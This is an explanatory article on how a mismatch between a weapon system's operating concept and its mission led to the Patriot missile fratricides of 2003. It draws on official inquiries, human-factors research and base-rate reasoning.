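# Automation-induced errors in military systems whose operating concept does not fit the mission

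## How a system that works as designed can lead its crew into error

The Defense Science Board (2005), which independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied the Patriot missile system's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It found that the system's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software" seemed "a poor match to the conditions" of that war. The Patriot is a ground-based weapon against aircraft and missiles, with a radar, a control station for the crew, and launchers. The Army had prepared it for heavy missile attacks. In the 30 days of the war, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights around them. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, but Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft.

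The operating philosophy in the Board's sentence is the general rule for whether the machine or the operator decides, and how far the operator should trust the machine. The Army trained Patriot operators to trust the software. The operating protocol consists of the procedures and system modes that put that philosophy into practice. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The 2003 protocol was largely automatic. The displays show the crew what is happening outside the control station. The Board's full report is secret, but a hypothetical example of a display problem is a screen that draws the same missile symbol whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. The software contains the rules the computer uses to sort objects and select targets. A rule that labels every fast, steeply descending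 object a missile would do little harm in an empty sky but a lot in a crowded one.

### Mismatch, and the errors that come from it

An operating concept is the stated or implied account of how people will use a system. It covers the mission, the surroundings, the crew, the connections to other systems, and the division of work between people and machine. A mismatch is a difference between the conditions assumed in the operating concept and those of the actual mission that is large enough to change how often or how badly the system errs.

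The Patriot's automatic mode is a clear example. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer at the prime contractor telling him that the company had adapted its engagement logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping long-range nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where it was reasonable to let the computer run the battle. The Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air, where misidentification is much more likely. That difference is a matter of record apart from Hawley's account of the logic's origin, which rests on one remembered conversation, though Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s.

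An automation-induced error is an error by the combined crew and machine that would not have taken that form without the automation. The term covers both a wrong shot that the computer fires unprompted and one that an operator approves on the computer's recommendation.

A mismatch between a system's operating concept and its mission differs from a component failure, which an engineer can fix by replacing the part that no longer meets its specification. Replacing parts does not fix a mismatch, because every part may already meet its specification. An automation-induced error also differs from a slip, which is an action the operator did not intend, such as pressing the wrong key. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the Patriot crews of 2003 did what they were trained to do and what their commanders encouraged, which makes slips a poor explanation for what happened.

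Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing available contrary evidence, is harder to separate from automation-induced error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Bias can cause an automation-induced error, but a crew with ten seconds and a single screen may have no contrary evidence to weigh. Such a crew can follow the machine into error without any bias, and training in scepticism would not help it much.

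Two questions help to classify a real case. The first is whether the error would have taken the same form without the automation. The second is whether it would have been as likely if the same automation had been used in the mission the designers had in mind. The answers are seldom clear. The Defense Science Board listed the mismatch between operating concept and mission third among the Patriot's shortfalls, after equipment that performed poorly at recognising friendly aircraft and weak information sharing between air defence systems. It also warned that the data were often too sparse to establish exact causes.

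### How a crew learns what is in the sky

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. A single echo gives only a point, so the computer links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. An operator or a program then has to classify and identify the track. Classification means deciding what the object is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. Identification means deciding whose it is, with labels such as friend, unknown or hostile. According to Kahn and colleagues, the evidence for a track's identity consists of its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to IFF. On both the Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's comparable shipboard system, an operator can weigh this evidence or let the computer apply preset rules.

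In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship or ground unit transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft should send back the correct reply. A correct reply is good evidence of a friend. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be off, broken or loaded with the wrong code, or the equipment that sent the signal may be faulty. The Defense Science Board judged that Mode IV, the form of IFF that coalition forces relied on in 2003, "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises.

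When time is short, a crew can treat a contact as hostile because it gives no correct IFF reply. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns sailors that IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning and advises them to send aircraft to look at the contact. If there is little time and no correct reply comes, however, the manual says "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A wrong classification makes the problem worse because missiles carry no transponders, so once a friendly aircraft's track is labeled a missile, the missing reply seems to confirm the label.

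The classification also determines which protocol applies. Kelsey Atherton, in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, reports that a later Army manual allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide (attacks on a force's own or allied people or equipment). Crews typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. In both of the 2003 shootdowns, the aircraft was labeled a missile, so a rule about aircraft would not have applied.

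In Hawley's outline of the Patriot's sequence, after classification the crew adds what it knows from outside sources, decides whether the track is hostile and a valid target, and applies the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when a unit may fire. An operator can still abort the missile in flight. A person could therefore catch a wrong label at several points.

### Supervisory control and the work it leaves to people

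Catching wrong labels is part of what engineers call supervisory control, in which the machine acts and the human monitors it and intervenes when needed. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's interest in spaceflight. Radio signals take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so controllers on the ground cannot steer it moment by moment, and some of the control has to be on board.

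Sheridan also drew up a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the operator. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. The Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond closely to levels 5 and 6. A crew that does nothing through inattention therefore prevents a shot at level 5 but permits one at level 6.

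*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is still the usual starting point for explaining why this sort of monitoring is so hard. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard people as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they cannot think how to automate, mostly watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and a feel for the current state of the process that takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire that feel. An operator who has to intervene at once has minimal information to act on.

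Operators also cannot verify a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer was given the job because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. They can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the job, it is unclear on what basis they would decide that. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task." Her earlier ironies lead to the last, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

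Bainbridge drew on other people's studies, mostly of industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. The military case is harder because an air defence crew has seconds to respond where a plant operator often has minutes. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who was looking into the Patriot shootdowns, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make crews vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, who received the question, came to think it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He does not conclude that crews should do everything by hand. In a mass missile attack, operators who insisted on approving each step would be overwhelmed, so trusting the machine too little can then be as dangerous as trusting it too much.

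In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms for these failures that the field still uses. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that could help. It is commonly caused by frequent false alarms, often because the designers did not consider how rare the real event would be. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator's role as a by-product of the automation. Abuse can also promote misuse and disuse.

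A mismatch between operating concept and mission is closest to abuse, but it does not fit that category exactly, because a design team can carefully plan the crew's work for the mission it expects and commanders can then send the crew on a different one.

### From a philosophy to what crews actually do

An assumption made in an office passes through several stages before it affects a decision to fire. In *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, Degani and Wiener (1994) described these stages for airlines as the four P's: philosophy, policies, procedures and practices. In their example, an airline's philosophy is that automation is just another tool to help the pilot. Its policy is therefore to leave the use of automatic features to the crew's discretion, within reason. Its procedure for an instrument approach requires the crew to decide first how much automation to use, and the settings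 follow from that choice. Practice is whatever the crew then does. For a military system, policies and procedures together correspond roughly to the operating protocol.

Departments outside flight operations can influence cockpit procedures. At one airline, the marketing department wanted captains at the cockpit door in time to say goodbye to first-class passengers, so first officers ran most of a checklist alone, though both pilots would normally have run it together.

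Degani and Wiener wanted airlines to shrink the gap between procedure and practice, but they distrusted investigators' usual label for it, "pilot deviation from basic operational procedures". An earlier study of 93 accidents that destroyed jet airliners had named such deviation as the leading crew-caused factor, at 33 per cent. Degani and Wiener argued for first asking whether the procedures suited the operating environment. When a military system's operating concept does not fit the mission, a crew can follow the procedure exactly and still make an error. Stricter standardisation, the airlines' usual remedy, would then make crews repeat the error more consistently.

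There is a case for leaving crews some freedom. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the discipline tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of its remedies would work without that variation. Degani and Wiener describe the DC-10 that lost all its hydraulics, and with them its normal controls, before crash-landing at Sioux City. When the captain asked his flight engineer for the procedure, the engineer replied, "There is none." The crew improvised, and well over half the passengers survived. Degani and Wiener believed that their scheme might also suit military operations, but their evidence came from airlines. Airline pilots fly the real mission every day and can report a bad procedure the same week, whereas an air defence crew may first carry out its real mission in a war.

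### The path from mismatch to error

The trouble begins when designers build an assumption into the system, which may be as a threshold, a default mode, a crew size or the length of a training course. After that, nobody has to state it again. The Patriot's designers assumed that missiles would come in large numbers and leave little time to respond.

Then the mission changes, but the system does not. Atherton's Brookings article describes how coalition forces in Iraq quickly won control of the air, and the airspace around the batteries held many allied aircraft and very few enemy missiles.

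At this point the machine's output becomes less reliable or less relevant, although nothing in it has broken. A rough calculation from the Defense Science Board's figures shows how. Let *m* be the number of enemy missiles that the batteries engage, *a* the number of friendly flights, and *f* the chance that any one flight draws a mistaken engagement. The share of all engagements that are mistaken is then

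*fa* / (*m* + *fa*).

In 2003 there were 9 Iraqi missiles, 41,000 friendly flights and two mistaken engagements. About 1 friendly flight in 20,000 was therefore mistaken for a missile, and 2 of the 11 missile labels, or 18 per cent, were wrong. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, with the same number of flights and the same error rate per flight, only 2 labels in 902, about 0.2 per cent, would have been wrong. The software and the danger to each friendly flight are the same in both cases, but crews should doubt a missile label far more in the first. Two events are too few to estimate the error rate with any confidence, and many of the 41,000 flights may never have come near a Patriot, but whatever the exact rate, a larger share of missile labels will be wrong when there are fewer real missiles.

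The symbol for a missile looks the same in the war with nine missiles and in the war with 900, so the display does not show the crew that conditions have changed. Bainbridge warned that an interface ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop. The Drop-Track function in Aegis illustrates the risk. As Kahn and colleagues describe it, the function automatically removes tracks from the operator's screen if they meet preset criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. This helps the crew as long as only false tracks meet the criteria, but if a real object meets them, its track is removed too.

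The operator is the remaining safeguard, but the procedure may leave them neither time nor reason to doubt the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default and noted that ballistic missiles leave little time for decisions. Critics of the training found that it favoured rote drills over judgement. In Hawley's experience, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. Ding (2024) accepts that human error played a part in military accidents but argues that the way developers built the systems set their users up to fail. Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot trainees how to query the system about its classifications, but this helps only if the crew has time to do so.

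## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The decision to fire a Patriot usually rests with two soldiers who sit side by side at radar screens in the engagement control station, a compartment on the back of a truck. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes how they divide the work. The tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage. The tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. Their battery reports to a battalion command post, the Information and Coordination Central (ICC), where a tactical director oversees several batteries.

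Each soldier sees a map covered with symbols, green for friendly tracks, amber for unknown and red for hostile. The same map can show defended areas, weapon control zones, terrain that blocks the radar and predicted intercept points, which Bertuccelli considered clutter. To find out more about a track, the assistant selects it with a joystick. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a Dallas television journalist embedded with a Patriot battalion, describes a tab called "track amplification data", which shows whether an object is flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The crew therefore had to look up an object's speed, the most useful single fact for telling the two apart.

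Before it displays a missile symbol, the computer compares the track with stored criteria, such as the object's flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. A crew that takes the missing reply as confirmation of the label is therefore mostly counting the same evidence twice.

Bertuccelli estimated how long each step takes when engaging a ballistic missile. The radar and other sensors take about 20 seconds to detect the launch. The officer then takes 10 to 60 seconds to check the launch, the expected impact point and the identity. Choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor takes another 20 seconds. Iraq's Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes, so a crew that spent the full minute on checks would still have had some time to spare, though not much if the battery had detected the missile late.

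In the 2003 war, the Patriot was assigned only to defend against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, the batteries had no air defence role, only a right to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, "Why were the Patriots even shooting at aircraft?" He pointed out that the coalition controlled the airspace, so almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British. But neither of the crews that shot down an aircraft believed it was firing at one.

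### The Tornado, 23 March

The fullest public account of any of the three incidents is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Tornado, a two-seat strike aircraft, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time. The ground crew had checked its IFF before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches again in the air. The pilot had just begun his descent, at 17,938 feet, when a Patriot missile struck the aircraft and killed both men.

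The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the contact and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The inquiry named the computer's classification criteria as a contributory factor. They were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This is the clearest evidence in the case that the operating concept did not fit the mission. Broad criteria make some sense for a battery that the Army might send anywhere, since narrow ones could miss a weapon that intelligence had overlooked. In Kuwait they mainly exposed friendly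 aircraft to misclassification.

Firing doctrine and training made the problem worse. The Army taught crews to trust the system, and to react quickly and engage early, a habit meant for mass attacks. It drilled them on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

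The crew also had little contact with other units because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. It could reach its battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had the proper voice and data links. The inquiry considered that a crew with a wider picture of the situation would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Even so, the rules let the battery fire in self-defence.

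Both ends of the IFF exchange had problems. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during its mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, and some such failures might not show up in the cockpit. On the ground, the battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry suspected that the missing links to battalion had made those codes harder to obtain, and it counted the lack of codes as another contributory factor. It is unclear how much the codes would have helped, because if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

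The airspace planners had not allowed for the Patriot batteries. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for a return to base, but the inquiry thought it might have taken a different route if those procedures had reflected where the Patriots were and which way they pointed. The procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed was of no use to a crew that did not know about the failure.

A component failure was decisive in this case, since the inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. On the same day Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. He listed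 the failed IFF, the wide classification criteria, and rules of engagement too weak to protect an aircraft whose IFF was not working. The British account explains more, because the operating concept determined what would happen to an aircraft without a working transponder, and a force that flies tens of thousands of missions will have some aircraft return in that state.

The remedies only partly followed that reasoning. The commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every type of IFF failure. The RAF had no authority over the criteria in the US Patriot's computer, and the published recommendations on the Patriot went no further than sending the US investigators the full report and having British liaison officers follow up on American action.

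### The F-16, 24 March

About a day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board counted this as the third fratricide incident of the war and reported that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy surface-to-air missile system.

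Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on pilots who dropped chaff and manoeuvred hard when a Patriot radar locked on to them. They also made frantic calls to AWACS, the coalition's airborne radar and control aircraft, to have the lock broken. The Tornado's loss gave aircrews a stronger reason to take these locks seriously.

This is a weak case of automation-induced error. A pilot chose to fire on the battery, and he might have done the same if a soldier had pointed the radar by hand. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. No official account confirms this, but if it is true, nobody was at the console to notice that the radar was tracking a friendly aircraft. The incident does help show how badly the anti-radiation criteria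 fitted this war. None of the US Patriot engagements was against a real anti-radiation missile, and the one that hit a Patriot radar that week came from an American aircraft.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

Patriot crews had been seeing false missile tracks since before the invasion. Riggs was in his battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when an incoming ballistic missile appeared on the screens and an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the tracks matched no real object. An officer wrote daily reports about them for higher command, and Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce them for practice. An internal Army report, posted on a public website by mistake, recorded that a battery in Jordan had encountered the problem before the war and that units in Kuwait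 had not heard about it.

After the Tornado shootdown, according to Hawley, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This was meant to give commanders a chance to review each shot beforehand.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back towards the carrier Kitty Hawk alongside another F/A-18 after a raid near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. One Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the ICC, which designated the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake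 and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. With each report the operators grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

That confidence was less justified than it seemed. The two batteries and the command post used the same kind of radar and the same classification rules, and each had heard from the others, so their assessments were not independent. The circumstances also made the track easier to believe. Riggs's sources said that the symbol looked more convincing than any earlier false track, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. Intelligence briefings had predicted chemical missile attacks in that area.

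The tactical director at the ICC then ordered the launchers brought to ready. Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare to engage, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired at once. According to Riggs, nobody had yet checked the track's speed. Two interceptors went up. UPI (2003) described this as one of the Patriot's three automatic firing options, meant to assure a kill. In NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, White's father said Navy officials had told him that White radioed that he had seen the launches and tried to evade, and that the missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

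In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have readied the launchers. The error depended on the automation, but it also resulted directly from a change meant to restore human judgement. With that change, commanders had made the order to ready the launchers an order to fire, although it did not sound like one. In the mass attack that the Patriot's designers expected, this ambiguity would have done little harm, because a director who readied his launchers would almost always have wanted them to fire a moment later. It became deadly in a war where the right response to a missile symbol was often to wait.

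Riggs describes two cases in which crews using the same software held fire. About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the surviving F/A-18's symbol change from unknown to ballistic missile. The crew had orders to launch, but it was further back and had more time, so its officers held fire to examine the flight data. The next day, the battery that had killed White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the ICC and had authority to shoot, but its crew no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs relied on unnamed Army sources for both accounts, though UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) also reported that Patriots had nearly shot down another F-18. If the accounts are accurate, crews could catch the error when they had time to check the data or a reason to distrust the system.

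Investigators disagreed about how much blame the tactical director deserved. Central Command found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status but decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand because the director had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation was made in hindsight. If White's father was right about the timing, the director had less than ten seconds to realise that his order had started an engagement, decide that the target was false, and stop the engagement.

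After White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. Patriots fired no more missiles in the war, but they also had no more Iraqi targets to engage, so the effect of the restriction was never tested.

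### IFF, shared awareness and the operating concept

The Defense Science Board identified shortfalls in IFF, in shared awareness among air defence systems and in the operating concept, but they are not equally relevant to the two shootdowns.

Poor IFF explains much of the Tornado shootdown. The Board was puzzled that a weakness well known from exercises had never received enough support for a robust fix. It recommended repairing Mode 4 and adding protections that do not depend on it, such as safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Poor IFF explains less of the F/A-18 shootdown. Central Command did not publicly blame White's transponder, and if the target was a false track, as Hawley maintains, no aircraft was at the plotted position to reply.

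On shared awareness, the Board found that people assumed the Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely exchanged data and matched up their tracks, but the links and software to do this were "simply not there". A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", as the one that shot down the Tornado was. The two batteries that reported White's aircraft as a missile were in touch with their command post, but their matching reports made everyone more confident in the mistaken identification. They had no outside source that could have told them two Navy jets were passing overhead. More connections would have helped only if they had provided a different kind of evidence.

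The operating concept contributed to both shootdowns because each crew had little reason to question a missile label and very little time to do so. The Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. In a later study of causes, the Army Research Laboratory traced the crews' trust to earlier decisions about design and testing.

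The operating concept was not the sole cause of either loss. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and an aircraft controller with a direct line to the battery might have saved White. The Board described a complex chain of events. But transponder faults and missing communication links were common in this force, and the operating concept made very little allowance for them.

The Board also expected future wars to be harder, with Patriots fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time. Its remedy may not suit all of these wars, since a mass attack could still overwhelm a crew that has to examine each track.

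### The same software in two wars

The size of the force made even rare errors likely. Up to 40 American and 22 allied fire units (batteries with their own radar and launchers) took part, and aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). Given these numbers, the Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports the Army's count of 11 engagements by US units, two of which were fratricides. In ten of the 11 engagements, the target had been labeled a ballistic missile, wrongly in one case. In the other, it had been wrongly labeled an anti-radiation missile.

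Those figures count shots fired after crews had a chance to intervene. An illustrative example can show what the software alone presents to a crew. It assumes that the computer recognises every real missile and misclassifies a friendly aircraft as a missile once in every 10,000 sorties on average. This rate is invented because nobody has published the real one. The example applies it to the 2003 war and to an imagined mass attack with 400 hostile missiles and 400 friendly flights.

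| | War like that of 2003 | Mass attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real missiles | 9 | 400 |
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 400 |
| Expected false missile labels | 4.1 | 0.04 |
| Share of missile labels that are false | 31 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

Whether a crew should trust the same software depends on the war it is fighting. In the mass attack, a crew that fires at every missile symbol will be wrong about once in 10,000 shots, and stopping to check would waste time it needs. In the other war, firing at every missile symbol would kill a friendly crew nearly one time in three.

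An error rate like this could easily escape notice in peacetime. In an exercise with 500 friendly flights, the chance of even one being mislabelled as a missile would be about 5 per cent, so the testers would probably report no such errors.

It does not follow that a crew should hold fire whenever a third of its alarms are false. That depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the label is right, *M* the loss if a real missile gets through, and *A* the loss if the crew shoots down a friendly aircraft. If firing always stops the missile, and there is no time to learn more, firing is the better choice when

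*pM* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently *p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

Bertuccelli supposed that failing to launch might lead to thousands of deaths, and launching wrongly to fewer than ten. If *M* is 1,000 and *A* is 10, firing is right whenever the label has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being correct. This may explain why crews left the system in automatic mode if the radar had a problem, a question Bertuccelli raised. Soldiers who expected chemical warheads had reason to prefer a false alarm to a miss.

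The calculation is different for the Tornado. A battery that fires at an anti-radiation missile is protecting its own radar and the soldiers nearby, so the possible losses from firing by mistake and from failing to fire at a real missile are much closer to equal. If they are equal, the crew should fire only when the missile is more likely than not to be real. US Patriots engaged no real anti-radiation missiles in the war, so that condition was probably not met.

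A quick check was far more valuable in the 2003 war than it would be in a mass attack. Looking at a track's speed takes seconds and removes most of the doubt about whether it is an aircraft. A protocol suited to Iraq would have preserved time for this check, perhaps by automatically displaying the speed next to every missile symbol.

The example probably makes the software look more accurate than it was. Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If there were only 200, alongside nine real missiles, then about 96 per cent of the missile tracks on Patriot screens were false. Some of these may be the same track seen by several batteries, and crews apparently learned to dismiss most of them. The example also assumes that false labels come from friendly flights. If radar interference produced many of them, their number would have grown with the number of radars close together,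 and they could have appeared even with no aircraft in the sky. Friendly aircraft would then have mattered mainly because a missile fired at a false track could hit them.

### What is still secret or in dispute

Much of the evidence is not public because the Army's board of inquiry reports and the Defense Science Board's full report are classified. Riggs reported that none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot down White was working, which would make an exact reconstruction nearly impossible.

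How the Tornado engagement began is uncertain. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile after having about a minute to decide. Bertuccelli reported a belief that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode, in which case the crew let the computer proceed. The British inquiry is the better source because it had witness statements from both countries, but its published summary omits the mode. Riggs's sources said that the radar had shown the Tornado as a cruise missile, which is probably a mistake because it conflicts with the British finding that the aircraft was classified as an anti-radiation missile.

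For the F/A-18, the dispute is over what the radar had detected. Central Command said operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile, but never explained how they could confuse a plane's radar profile with that of something much faster. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the aircraft had been misclassified, but in 2017 he said that electromagnetic interference had created a missile track where there was no object. The interceptor, a PAC-3 that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, then found White's aircraft instead. This version would explain the speed. But Riggs's sources described one missile track and one unknown track when two F/A-18s were in the air, and said the unknown track later became a missile track too. That looks more like two misclassified aircraft. Better classification criteria would help if the system misread an aircraft, while fixing interference would require changes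 to the radars or to how closely units place them.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had testified to Congress about the Patriot's poor performance in the 1991 Gulf War, told Riggs that the Army's Patriot organisation had a long history of failing to fix or acknowledge problems, and that its knowledge of the false tracks raised questions of negligence. Central Command's finding of no negligence in the Tornado case does not rebut this charge, because it concerned the soldiers at the console. The internal Army report on the battery in Jordan partly supports Postol. It shows that someone knew of false tracks before the invasion and that the warning did not reach units that needed it, but not that senior officers understood the danger to aircraft and chose to ignore it. Riggs's sources said that false missile tracks were still appearing in exercises at Fort Bliss, the Patriot's home base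 in Texas, months after the war.

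## Why twenty years of reviews missed the Patriot's problem

In 2004, after the Army's boards of inquiry had gone through the 2003 shootdowns step by step, Major General Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, brought in the Army Research Laboratory. He wanted to know how the Patriot branch had reached the point where such incidents were "almost inevitable", as Hawley later put it. Vane complained of operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation", and the project was named Patriot Vigilance after the first phrase. Through the summer and autumn, Hawley's team read the boards' papers, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, and watched crews train and operate, and they briefed Vane in October.

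This was a case study with no comparison group of crews trained differently. It could trace a plausible chain of decisions but not measure how much each one mattered. Outsiders also depend heavily on Hawley's summary of the boards' classified papers.

### From automation to unquestioning trust

The team's causal model starts with "undisciplined automation", which Parasuraman and Riley call *abuse*. Patriot crews had to do whatever the computer could not handle. During design and testing, the Army and its contractors paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether soldiers could reasonably do them, how to train soldiers for them, or how reliably crew and computer would make decisions together.

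A series of operational tests then showed that the engagement logic sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the finding was never added to operator training or battle procedures. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence and ways to recognise an aircraft without its cooperation. Users might have pressed them harder if the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had not made the branch confident. Crews still believed that the computer would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

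Before the Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley took part in studies which suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its logic handled ambiguous cases badly. The Army first instructed units not to use automatic mode, a protocol that fitted the Patriot's original mission of defence against aircraft. It then gave the Patriot a second mission, defence against ballistic missiles, which move too fast for semi-automatic mode, and in 1991 crews switched to automatic mode to engage Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near-fratricides even then. The new protocol fitted missile defence only if the computer could tell a missile from an aircraft, and the early studies had found that it handled ambiguous cases poorly.

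Training strengthened the crews' trust. Units practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, repeating a routine until they mastered it. Evaluators scored the routine, and crews and commanders took good scores to mean they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the engagement control station and the battalion command post, and after 1991 it used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Its own board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard."

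The model accounts well for crews who fired at a symbol without checking it, but less well for the order to ready the launchers on 2 April. A more expert director might have remembered which mode the batteries were in, but commanders had created the potential for this mistake only days earlier, because they no longer trusted the system unquestioningly.

### What the reviewers looked at

Throughout these years the Army had a programme, MANPRINT, that should have caught the problem. It was the Army's version of human systems integration, the engineering discipline that treats crew, training, workload and safety as part of the system. The officer who managed Patriot requirements at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command asked Hawley's team, after more than 20 years of MANPRINT work on the Patriot, "How did we miss all of the things you wrote about?" To find out, the team reviewed the available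 assessments and test reports back to the mid-1980s.

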